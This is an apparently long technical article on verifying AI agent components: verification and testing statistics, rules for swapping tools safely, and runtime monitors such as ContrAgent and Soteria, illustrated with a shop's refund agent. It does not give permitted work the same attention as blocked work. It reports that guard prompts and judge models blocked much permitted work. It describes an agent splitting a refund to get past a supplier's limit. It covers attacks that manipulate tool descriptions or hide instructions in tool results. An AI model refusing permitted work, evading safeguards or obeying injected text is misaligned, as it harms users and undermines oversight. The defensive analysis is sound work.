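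A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Vibecheck, which the coding agent Claude Code wrote in two months, came second and gave none. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most verifiers give no evidence that others could use to check a "proved" verdict. The organizers want to require such evidence eventually, as proof-carrying code does.

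Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds its numbers. An input close to a boundary can therefore violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organizers fixed the version of the software that checks counterexamples, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't remove the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic.

### From small classifiers to language models

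The sentence classifier in the table is the closest match to `fraud_score`. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. Researchers defined each region by generating variants of a sentence with the same meaning and drawing the smallest box around their embeddings. The classifier had to give every point in the box the same class. The winner and the runner-up both proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

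These results are about boxes of numbers, so applying them to sentences takes some care. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. A customer may also phrase a request in a way the researchers didn't generate, and its embedding may lie outside the box. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that computes the embeddings.

Even this can't yet be done for a language model that works as a sub-agent. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention in GPT-2's first two layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) also analyses GPT-2 one layer at a time, because verifiers don't yet scale to the full model. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards, has more than ten thousand times as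 many parameters as the vision transformers in the table. Sub-agents are often much larger, and an operator who rents one over the internet doesn't have access to the weights needed to verify it.

More computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to describe the region X. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of inputs covered by a claim about all texts of up to n tokens grows exponentially with n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model must try them all. To avoid this, it needs a compact description of the permitted inputs, such as a grammar, and access to the model's structure.

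The property may also be false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may have been harmless, since dictionary synonyms don't always fit the context. Requiring stability everywhere would be wrong in any case, because an agent must treat "refund 20 euros" and "refund 200 euros" differently even though they differ by only one character. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* similarly objects to limiting how fast a model's output can change, because such limits prevent the sharp distinctions that exact tasks require.

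### Failure rates estimated from tests

If nobody can verify a component, a team can still run it many times and estimate how often it fails. Some verification tools do this too. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV has a statistical method for larger networks that gives "only probabilistic guarantees".

Let p be the probability that the component fails on a request drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the probability of 300 trials without a failure would be

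0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a component's failure rate is about 1%, because a component with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. After n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. For a shop with 10,000 requests a month, a failure rate of 1% means about 100 mistakes a month.

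Small failure rates add up over a task. If an agent takes ten steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, all ten succeed with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

For 100 steps, the success rate is 37%. Dependence between the steps doesn't make the ten-step case much worse. In the worst case, where no two steps ever fail on the same task, the failure rates add up to 10% and the agent still succeeds 90% of the time. If the steps tend to fail on the same difficult requests, it succeeds more often.

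The 99% must hold for the inputs that each step receives from earlier steps, which may be more unusual than those a tester would choose. Combining ten separate tests also lowers the statistical confidence. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 50%. The shop can avoid both problems by running 300 tasks from start to finish.

Testing takes a very large number of trials when the tolerable failure rate is one in a million. Rare-event methods sample likely failures more often, then correct the estimate for that bias. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods of this type for neural networks give estimates with no guarantee of accuracy, and it proposes bounds with such a guarantee for language models.

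### When the bound doesn't hold

The 1% bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester takes 30 requests and runs each one ten times. If each request gives the same result all ten times, the repetitions add no information. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

Choosing the best of several versions also weakens the bound. If the shop tests 20 versions of a prompt on 300 new requests each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes without a failure. The shop should choose a version first and then test it on requests that weren't used to choose it. Likewise, a developer who has fixed the failures in a test set can't reuse that set to estimate how many remain.

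The test requests must also resemble the real ones. Let w be the share of real requests that belong to a type missing from the test, p₀ the failure rate on the types that the test included, and p₁ the rate on the missing type. The overall rate is

p = (1 − w)p₀ + w·p₁.

Suppose the shop begins selling through another website, and 5% of its refund requests soon come from there in an unfamiliar format. If the classifier fails on 40% of these requests and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is about 3%, three times the bound. If it fails on all the requests in the new format, the rate is about 6%. The 300 earlier trials give no information about p₁.

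Even a representative sample can miss the cases that matter most. If two requests in a thousand are fraudulent, a classifier that approves everything has a failure rate of only 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of passing all 300 trials in a random sample. To measure how often `fraud_score` misses a fraud, the shop needs a separate sample of frauds, and 300 proven cases may take years to collect.

The bound also does not apply when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure, because a failure rate is an average over ordinary requests. If one wording in 10,000 gets a false claim approved, honest customers will rarely use it by accident, but a fraudster can try thousands of wordings and reuse the one that works. A proof over a region is more useful here than an average because it covers even the worst input in that region.

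A failed search for bad inputs is weaker evidence than a proof. One benchmark in the 2026 contest contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the standard search method, which changes an input step by step to move it toward a violation. SuperSimple, a basic tool that relies on this search, found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Checking each output instead of the model

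An agent framework can sometimes do without any guarantee about the model. If a program check(x, y) accepts an output y only when it is right for the input x, then every output that passes is right, however the model produced it and whoever chose the input. If the check rejects an output, the framework can run the model again or pass the case to a person.

Checking a model's output works well for proofs, because a small checker can establish whether a proof is valid. It also works for some steps in processing a refund. If a sub-agent adds up the prices of three damaged items, ordinary code can look up the prices and add them again. If the sub-agent extracts an order number from a customer's message, code can check that the order exists and belongs to that customer. That check is incomplete, because the customer may have two orders and mean the other one.

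A checker can verify an output reliably and with little effort when the output's correctness depends only on information the checker can read, and when checking is easier than producing the answer. `fraud_score` fails the first condition because no program can look up whether a customer lied. Summaries often fail the second because checking whether a summary omits something important may take as long as writing one. The check must also run before the agent acts on the output, or the refund may already have gone out.

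Where no program can check the output, developers often have a second language model judge it. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 900 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so about 1.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. Asking the model again after each rejection produces more accepted answers but doesn't lower that percentage. The 1.1% figure holds only if the judge accepts one in ten of the wrong answers that this particular model gives. If both models misread the same misleading message, the judge may accept far more.

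The shop can't check each fraud score, but it can limit what depends on one. It could let the agent pay refunds of up to 5,000 cents when the score is low and send larger ones to a person. It could also have someone investigate 300 randomly chosen paid refunds every three months. The sample would represent that period's paid refunds, but it can't measure how often the classifier turns away honest customers. If the shop switches to another classifier, it has to start the count again.

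## When one component can safely replace another

Operators often replace parts of working agents. The shop might move `issue_refund` to another payment provider, connect a different company's refund server or retrain `fraud_score`. Operators could avoid repeating every test after each change if they knew in advance that the replacement couldn't break anything. One component is substitutable for another if every system that worked correctly with the original also works correctly with the replacement.

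In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out exact conditions under which one component of an ordinary program can safely replace another. These conditions still make sense for an agent's tools, but they protect only callers that rely solely on the specification, which language models don't.

### The classical conditions

The conditions come from Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing's *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), which is about types in object-oriented programs. A type combines data with the operations that read or change it, much as the shop's server combines the refund records with the tools that work on them. Liskov and Wing require that any property provable from the original's specification also be true of the replacement.

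Matching operation names and argument types don't guarantee that one component can safely replace another. A stack returns the most recently added item first, and a queue returns the oldest first. Both can have an operation `put` that adds a number and an operation `get` that removes one, so a compiler that checks only the types would accept either in place of the other. A program written for a stack would process its data in the wrong order if it were given a queue.

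Let P₁ and Q₁ be the precondition and postcondition of the original component, E₁ the set of errors it can report, I₁ its invariant (a statement that is true in every state) and H₁ its history rule. Let P₂, Q₂, E₂, I₂ and H₂ be the corresponding items for the replacement.

| Rule | Formula | What it requires of a refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P₁ ⟹ P₂ | It accepts every request that the original accepted |
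| Postcondition | P₁ ∧ Q₂ ⟹ Q₁ | On those requests, it changes the records as the original's contract requires |
| Errors | E₂ ⊆ E₁ | It reports no new kinds of error |
| Invariant | I₂ ⟹ I₁ | Refunds on an order still never exceed its price |
| History | H₂ ⟹ H₁ | An order's refunded total still never falls |

Toth writes in *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* that a replacement must "require no more and promise no less" than the original. Liskov and Wing consider only safety properties, which hold as long as nothing bad happens. A replacement that takes ten minutes per refund can therefore satisfy every row of the table.

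Their own postcondition rule is the stricter Q₂ ⟹ Q₁, and Toth gives both versions. The difference shows up when a replacement accepts more than the original did. Suppose the new tool also accepts requests for more than the order has left to refund, and pays whatever is left:

r′(o) = r(o) + min(a, paid(o) − r(o)).

For every request that meets the original's precondition, this is the same as r′(o) = r(o) + a, so the version in the table accepts the new tool. The stricter version rejects it because of requests that no careful caller would make.

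An agent can't be relied on to make only proper requests, so its tools need the two-case contract, which also covers improper ones. Under that contract, the generous tool fails both versions of the rule because it pays where the original reported an error. The contract protects the shop from a careless agent, but it also reduces the number of tools that can safely replace the original.

The comparison takes an extra step if the replacement stores its data differently. Suppose the original keeps a running total of refunds for each order, and the replacement keeps a list of the individual refunds. The engineer then needs what Liskov and Wing call an abstraction function, which translates the new data into the old form. Here the function adds up the list, so refunds of 2,000 and 500 become a total of 2,500. The engineer then checks the original's rules on that total.

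A replacement may also bring extra tools, which can affect an agent that never calls them. Suppose the new server offers `void_refund`, which cancels a refund that someone entered by mistake. The customer service agent never calls it, but an accounting agent connected to the same server does, and an order's refunded total falls from 3,000 to 1,000 between two of the customer service agent's calls. Liskov and Wing included history rules because several users may share the same data.

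They also offer a different test, which an extra operation passes if the existing operations could have produced the same change. A tool `refund_everything(order_id)` passes because calling `issue_refund` with the remaining amount does the same thing. `void_refund` fails because no series of refunds lowers the total refunded.

### Two refund tools that fit the schema

Suppose two suppliers each offer a replacement for `issue_refund` with the same name, description and schemas as the original. Neither tool can pay more than €100 in one call. If asked for more, the first tool rejects the request, while the second pays €100 and reports that it paid the full amount.

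Consider a request for 15,000 cents on an order of 15,000 with no earlier refunds. It meets the original's precondition P₁. The first supplier's tool has the precondition

P₂: P₁ and a ≤ 10,000,

which the request doesn't meet, so the precondition rule fails. Liskov and Wing give a similar example from arithmetic: 32-bit integers can't replace 64-bit integers, because some calls that a user expects to succeed would fail.

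The second supplier's tool accepts the request, but its postcondition is

Q₂: r′(o) = r(o) + min(a, 10,000).

The refunded total rises by 10,000 instead of 15,000, so the postcondition rule fails.

A schema check detects neither problem, since 15,000 is a valid integer and both tools return results of the right form. If the first supplier had put the limit in the input schema as a maximum, the shop could have found it by comparing the two schemas. Instead, the agent discovers the limit when it gets an error. It can then pass the case to a person, but it might also split the refund into two calls of 7,500, bypassing a limit that the supplier meant as a safeguard. The second supplier's tool returns no error, so the agent tells the customer that €150 is on its way, and the shop learns of the mistake when the customer complains.

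Some contract checkers satisfy the precondition rule automatically by accepting any request that meets either the old precondition or the new one. Toth shows that this doesn't solve the problem. For the first supplier's tool, the checker would accept the request for 15,000 even though the code was written for at most 10,000, which Toth calls an unsafe execution.

### Why the conditions are enough for ordinary callers

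The argument for substitution has three premises:

1. The caller relies on nothing about the component except its specification.
2. The caller works correctly with every component that meets the specification.
3. The replacement meets the specification.
4. Therefore the caller works correctly with the replacement.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first explains how anyone could know the second. Nobody can test a caller with every component that might meet the specification, but a proof that uses only the specification covers them all.

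In *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction*, Leavens and Naumann explain how such a proof handles each call. The person or program writing the proof checks that the precondition holds, treats everything the component may change as unknown, and then assumes only the postcondition. One of their examples is a set of integers with an operation `add(i)`. Its contract requires that i is in the set afterwards and that the set hasn't shrunk. If a caller adds 1 to a set of three numbers, the proof can establish that the set now has at least three members, but not that it has four.

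This caution is justified because one of their implementations can store only unbroken ranges, so adding 1 to {5, 6, 7} produces {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. That is odd behaviour for a set, but it meets the contract, so a caller that relied only on the contract still works.

Leavens and Naumann (2015), in *Behavioral Subtyping, Specification Inheritance, And Modular Reasoning*, proved that conditions of this kind are both necessary and sufficient for such reasoning in a language like Java without parallel execution. "Necessary" means that if a replacement breaks the conditions, there is some possible caller whose proof was sound before and now leads to a false conclusion. That caller may never have been written, so a shop that never refunds more than €100 could still use either supplier's tool without trouble.

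The conditions are therefore stricter than most users need. Yang (2026) quotes a warning from 1988 that true behavioural compatibility "is more restrictive than generally supposed". An engineer who can read all the calling code may need to check only the properties that this code uses, but this is not possible when a language model generates the calls, because there is no calling code to read.

### A language model as the caller

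Everything in a language model's context can affect what it does next, including details that a component's specification doesn't cover. Suppose two refund tools meet the same contract and output schema, but one also returns three paragraphs of legal notices. A program that reads the field `refunded` would work the same way with either tool. A model receives the notices along with the number, and it may quote them to the customer or give less weight to the shop's instructions earlier in the context. Any change in wording, format or length changes the model's input, even if the contract allows it.

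The second premise fails too. Nobody has a proof that an agent handles refunds correctly with every tool that meets the contract, or even with the tool it has now. An agent that completes 90% of its refund tasks isn't a correct caller in the classical sense, so the theorem doesn't guarantee what the operator wants, which is to keep that 90% when the tool is replaced.

Much of the evidence on how a tool's wording affects a model's choices comes from research on attacks. *ToolFlood* (2026) lists several studies from 2025 in which small edits to a tool's text biased the model's choice. In one, attackers repeatedly revised a tool's name and description until models called it more often, although the text remained valid and looked harmless.

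Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, kept the text fixed and changed the behaviour. They took tools with recorded responses and made copies that had the same description but returned altered values or left out a field. With eight copies next to the original, methods that choose tools by their descriptions found the original about one time in nine, which is no better than guessing. (Comparing how the tools respond to test inputs worked far better, and belongs with the methods for noticing that a component has changed.)

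Although the second supplier's refund tool breaks the contract, it may also receive all the calls that went to the original, because the supplier copied the original's description.

### How an added tool changes the choice among the others

Adding a function that nobody calls to an ordinary program usually changes nothing, but adding a tool to an agent changes the list the model chooses from, even if the operator hasn't replaced anything.

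This happens most directly when there are too many tools to fit in the context. A search program, the retriever, then ranks the tools by how well their text matches the request and passes only the top few to the model. Suppose it passes three, and for a customer with a broken lamp it ranks `find_order` first, `send_voucher` second and `issue_refund` third. The operator then adds `refund_policy`, which ranks second and pushes `issue_refund` off the list. The model may now send a voucher instead of issuing a refund, even though it didn't call the new tool.

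Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, call this effect distraction and describe LLMCert-T, a method for measuring it. In their main set-up, the retriever searches 300 tools and shows the model ten. Each trial has ten rounds. In each round, a second language model writes five new tools to replace the previous five, taking into account which tool the first model chose last time. Each new tool has a name, a description, a privilege level and a schema, but no code, so it can affect the choice only through its text.

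A program then makes the new tools more competitive by copying the argument schema of a genuine tool, swapping some letters in the name for lookalikes and adding a marker such as "v2", "official" or "all-in-one". A trial counts as a success only if the model chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds. LLMCert-T uses 1,000 trials to compute an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the true success rate.

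The bound was about 20% both when the new tools were attractive but useless alternatives and when they were near-copies meant to crowd the list. In 89% of the near-copy trials, the reference tool dropped out of the top ten at some point. The bound stayed below 50% even when the retriever was forced to include a suitable tool, so the model itself was often choosing badly. Another test measured whether the model still picked a suitable tool when the new tools' text was written to provoke refusals. There too, the upper bound was below the lower bound that Yeon and colleagues measured without added tools. None of five countermeasures closed the gap in the two hardest tests.

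The 20% figure is easy to misread as meaning that the model chose wrongly four times out of five. Because one bad choice in ten rounds fails the whole trial, a model that chose well 85% of the time would end up there as well if the rounds were independent:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20.

Each set of new tools builds on the model's last choice, so the rounds aren't independent and the rate for a single choice can't be worked out this way. Yeon and colleagues justify the strict count for irreversible actions, such as payments, and also report a more lenient one.

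The models that chose the tools were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the new tools competed more strongly for selection than most tools in a real registry would. The results are therefore good evidence that added text can change a model's choice, but weaker evidence of how often this happens when a large commercial model chooses among ordinary tools. An upper bound shows only that a system performs no better than some figure, so a company that wants reassurance needs a lower bound, measured on the tools its own agent is likely to encounter.

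If a new tool has the same name, schema and description as the old one, and every call returns exactly the same text and has the same effects, the model's context is unchanged and it is as likely to act correctly as before. The shop comes close to this when it rewrites the code of `issue_refund` without changing the interface. If any of the text differs, the shop has to measure how the difference affects the model's behavior.

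### Negative flips in learned components

With a learned component such as `fraud_score`, the classical conditions are hard even to state, because nobody can write its postcondition as a formula. One can still ask that the new version get right whatever the old version got right. With R(x, y) meaning that y is a right result for input x, the condition is

R(x, f₁(x)) ⟹ R(x, f₂(x)) for every x.

A negative flip is a case that breaks this condition because the old version handled it correctly and the new version doesn't. A new version can have higher overall accuracy and still introduce negative flips, because accuracy only measures the share of cases handled correctly.

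Suppose the shop tests both versions on 1,000 past requests with known answers. A hundred of the requests came from another website, in a format that the old version handled badly.

| Requests | Old version right | New version right | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the other website | 40 | 95 | 2 | 57 |
| 900 others | 860 | 835 | 38 | 13 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 930 | 40 | 70 |

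The new version raises accuracy from 90% to 93% on 1,000 requests, but 40 requests that used to work now fail. Someone who knew only the two accuracy figures couldn't work out the number of these negative flips. It could be anything from 0, if the new version only fixed old mistakes, to 70, if all its mistakes were new.

A negative flip can do more damage than an old mistake because people have already adjusted to the old mistakes. Suppose the shop noticed that the classifier was unreliable on requests from the other website, and now has a person read all of them. The classifier decides only the remaining 900 requests, on which the old version makes 40 mistakes and the new one 65. The new version is more accurate overall, but it improves only on the requests that a person already reads, so switching to it increases the shop's errors by more than half. To benefit from the new version, the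 shop would also have to change its procedure.

Counting flips is harder if the component gives different answers to the same input, as language models often do. Suppose a sub-agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, independently each time. If the shop runs the same version twice, the first run succeeds and the second fails on

0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of tasks,

although nothing has changed. To allow for this, the shop can run the old version twice and see how many flips occur without any replacement. Only flips beyond that number are evidence against the new version.

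### Testing that a replacement isn't much worse

Since the shop can't prove that the agent will work as well with a new component, it can test whether the agent's success rate stays close to what it was. Let p₁ be the true success rate with the original, p₂ the rate with the replacement, and δ the largest loss that the shop will accept. The replacement is a statistical substitute if

p₂ > p₁ − δ.

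Medical researchers use the same criterion in non-inferiority tests, which check whether a cheaper or gentler drug works nearly as well as the standard one. The test starts from the assumption that the replacement is worse by at least δ. The shop accepts the replacement only if the results make that assumption implausible.

An ordinary significance test is a poor guide to whether a new version can safely replace the old one. It starts by assuming that the two are equally good, and a small test often misses a real difference. Suppose the agent completes 45 of 50 tasks with the old tool and 40 of 50 with the new one. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a true loss of 20 percentage points.

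The number of runs depends on two risks. The shop wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a replacement that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is exactly as good as the original (the test's power). In the normal distribution these correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842. The number of runs for each version is then approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

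With a success rate of 90% for both versions and a margin of 5 points,

n = 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 445.

After the runs, the shop subtracts the original's observed success rate from the replacement's, then subtracts 1.645 standard errors of that difference. The replacement passes if the result is above −5 percentage points. If the agent completes 400 of 445 tasks with the original, the replacement passes with 394 successes and fails with 393. The observed loss has to stay well under 5 points because the true loss may be larger.

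The figure of 445 is sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

| Margin | True success rate with the replacement | Runs for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 92% | about 210 |
| 5 points | 90% | about 445 |
| 5 points | 88% | about 1,340 |
| 2 points | 90% | about 2,780 |
| 1 point | 90% | about 11,130 |

Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed. If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, about 250 tasks are enough, with each version running every task once. The shop can also count the negative flips from the same runs.

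Setting the margin requires judgment about the harm a failure would do. For a shop with 10,000 requests a month, a 5-point margin means accepting up to 500 more failures a month. That may be tolerable if a person takes over the conversation after a failure, but not if the failure sends money to the wrong customer. The shop can use a 5-point margin for the task completion rate and still reject any version that makes even one such payment.

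### What a statistical substitute doesn't guarantee

The classical guarantee holds for every permitted input and every correct caller, whereas a result from 445 runs applies to tasks like those tested and to an agent with the same model, instructions and other tools. If the operator connects another server, the retriever may show the model a different list of tools. If the operator switches to a newer model, the caller has changed, so the old comparison no longer applies even though every component is the same.

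A success rate also leaves out any harm that doesn't stop the agent from finishing its task. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks in a setting where the behaviour of some tools had changed but their descriptions had not. Corrupted responses affected 15 of the tasks. A check on the tools' behaviour reduced that number to 9, but the agent's task success did not change.

Under classical substitution, if a second tool meets the first tool's specification and a third meets the second's, the third can also replace the first. But statistical substitutes can get worse with each replacement. A replacement whose true success rate is 2 percentage points lower has about a 40% chance of passing the test with 445 runs, and five such replacements in a row would lower the success rate from 90% to 80%. The shop can limit this decline by comparing each new version with the same early version instead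 of the latest one.

The test covers the effect of the new tool's wording on the model, which the classical conditions leave out. But it can miss faults that a contract check would find, so for a tool that moves money the shop has reason to do both. Suppose the second supplier's tool silently pays at most €100, 3% of the shop's refunds are larger than that, and the shop runs only the test. Even if it counts every underpayment as a failure, the success rate falls only from 90% to about 87%, and the tool has roughly a 30% chance of passing with 445 runs. With ten times as many runs, the chance rises to about 96%, because the true loss is smaller than the margin. Checking the contract finds the fault with one request for 15,000 cents (€150).

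## Rules over sequences of calls, checked while the agent runs

Some failures appear only when an agent combines components that each work correctly. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp but mistypes the order number as A-1024 instead of A-1042. The agent calls `find_customer(email)`, which returns the customer's record, and then `issue_refund("A-1024", 2999)`. Order A-1024 belongs to another customer, but it exists, cost more than 2,999 cents and has no earlier refunds, so the call meets the precondition. The refunded total rises by exactly 2,999, so both tools satisfy their contracts even though the shop has refunded the wrong order.

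Neither contract required the agent to check who owned the order. If the shop controls the tool, the simplest solution is to add a customer number to the tool's arguments and have the tool compare it with the order's owner. An operator who connects other suppliers' tools can't change the tools' code, but every call passes through the operator's framework, which can enforce a rule over the whole sequence of calls.

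A trace is the ordered record of an agent's calls,

(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ),

where aᵢ is the tool, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ the result. A trace rule permits some traces and forbids others. A runtime monitor follows the trace as it grows and blocks any call that would break a rule. Unlike an analysis before execution, it doesn't need the component's code.

### Promises that depend on other promises

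A check on the order's owner is useful only if the lookup reports the right owner. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such dependencies explicit. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that every system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also satisfies property P. For the shop:

- A: the owner that `find_order` reports is the order's real owner.
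- P: the agent refunds only orders that belong to the customer it is serving.

If `find_order` satisfies A by itself, and the agent satisfies P whenever A is true, the two together satisfy P. If the shop replaces `find_order`, the shop only has to check that the replacement satisfies A.

The reasoning is less safe when each part relies on the other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two processes. One repeatedly copies d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both values start at 0. Each process guarantees that its own value will always be 0, provided the other's is. When they run together, both values stay at 0, because the first process to write anything else would violate its guarantee while the other value was still 0.

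Each process can also promise that its value will eventually be 1 if the other's value is eventually 1. Each promise holds for its own process, but when the two processes run together, neither ever writes the first 1. In the shop, a refund agent might promise to pay eventually if a fraud agent eventually approves, while the fraud agent promises to approve eventually if the payment eventually appears in the ledger. Both agents can then wait forever without breaking their promises.

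"Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a particular moment, while "eventually 1" can fail without such a moment. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes circular promises sound for safety properties by requiring each guarantee to last one step longer than its assumption. If the assumption holds for the first n states, the guarantee must hold for the first n + 1. Both guarantees therefore hold in the first state, so they also hold in the second, and so on.

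Nobody can prove that a language model will follow a rule about which orders it may refund. A monitor can enforce the rule by blocking every call that would break it, but if the model omits a confirmation, the monitor can't make it send one. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still lists adapting assume-guarantee contracts to several agents working together as an open problem.

### From a sentence to an automaton

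Take the rule "look up the order before refunding it, and refund it at most once". For a given order, let `look` be true at a call that looks up the order and returns the current customer as its owner, and let `pay` be true at a call that refunds it. The rule has two parts:

(¬pay U look) ∨ G ¬pay

G (pay → ¬X F pay)

The letters are the operators of linear temporal logic on finite traces. "φ U ψ" means that ψ is true at some call and φ is true at every call before it. G means "at this call and all later ones", F means "at this call or some later one", and X means "at the next call". The first formula forbids a refund before the lookup, and its second half covers sessions with no refund. The second formula forbids any refund after the first. The last call has no next call, so any formula that begins with X is false there, and a refund at the end of a trace is allowed.

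Every formula in this logic can be translated into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each call. The automaton for this rule needs four states.

| State | After `look` | After `pay` | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked (start) | Checked | Violated | Unchecked |
| Checked | Checked | Refunded | Checked |
| Refunded | Refunded | Violated | Refunded |
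| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A trace satisfies the rule if it ends in any state except "violated". Here are two traces for an order of 2,999 cents:

| Step | Good trace | State | Bad trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_order("A-1042")` | Checked | `find_order("A-1042")` | Checked |
| 2 | `issue_refund("A-1042", 2999)` | Refunded | `issue_refund("A-1042", 1000)` | Refunded |
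| 3 | `send_message(…)` | Refunded | `issue_refund("A-1042", 1999)` | Violated |

Both refunds in the bad trace meet the tool's contract, because together they don't exceed the price. The monitor works out the next state before the tool runs, so it can block the second refund. With the mistyped number, the automaton for order A-1024 is still in the "unchecked" state when the agent tries to pay, so the monitor blocks that call too.

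The definition of `pay` needs care. If it covers every attempted refund, the monitor blocks a retry after the payment provider has refused the first attempt. If it covers only refunds that reported success, a refund that went through but whose response was lost doesn't count, so the agent can issue it again.

### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor published in September. Its rules are formulas like the ones above, built from tests that a program can run on a call. These tests check, for example, which tool the agent called, whether an argument or result matches a pattern, how large an amount is, and how often the agent has used a tool. Each contract has an assumption about the environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and a guarantee about the agent, so a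 report can distinguish a fault in the environment from a violation by the agent.

The logic cannot express a rule "for every order". A contract can compare an argument with a stored value, such as the order under discussion, but limiting `issue_refund` to one call would also block a legitimate refund on the customer's other order.

When a call would break a contract, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects it to a safe alternative or passes it to a person. ContrAgent tells the model why and, where possible, which step it missed. A rule such as "send a confirmation after each refund" stays pending until the session ends. ContrAgent then reminds the agent and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

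Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. The table gives averages over seven domains of 40 tasks each, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
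| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the judging model prevented most violations but also stopped much permitted work. With a weaker agent, the share of forbidden tasks that the prompt blocked fell to 45%. ContrAgent still blocked 98%, but its completion rate fell to 68%. The check before each call took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds with 38 to 65 contracts loaded.

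On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in tool results, the evidence is weaker because Xiao and colleagues only tested ContrAgent by replaying recorded runs. For GPT-4o, it would have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%. With a filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools, that share was 6.84% and the agent completed the same share of ordinary tasks, but the filter took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. A version of ContrAgent with rules learned from the attacks did much better, but they tested it on those same attacks. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose runtime was the starting point for the code.

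### Soteria

A monitor that checks one call at a time may let an agent start a task that the rules will prevent it from finishing. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, which appeared in November, have the agent write a plan and verify it before any tool runs. Soteria's rules can refer to every call and compare the data in different calls. The refund rule becomes:

- For every refund c, there is an earlier lookup c′ with the same order number.
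- For every two refunds c and c′, if c′ came before c, their order numbers differ.

The rules can also require a value to come from an earlier result. For example, a rule can require a refund amount to be derived from the order's record rather than made up by the model.

The plan is a small program with branches. Soteria translates it into Dafny and adds a log of calls, used only in the proof. Dafny has to prove that the log satisfies the rules at every point where the plan can end. If a refund plan omitted the lookup, the log would contain a refund but no lookup, so the proof would fail and the model would get the error message and try again. After eight failed retries, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan.

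The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the rules. It searches the actual trace and doesn't need a solver. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to see what else it can do.

He and colleagues tested four models on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve longer work with files and other tools. The competing systems were NeMo Guardrails, where a model judges each call, and two monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. Soteria had no violations in any test, while no other system had fewer than 5 on a benchmark. Here are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

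| Benchmark | Unguarded: tasks completed | Unguarded: completed without a violation | Soteria: completed without a violation | Cost per task, unguarded and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Toolathlon (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

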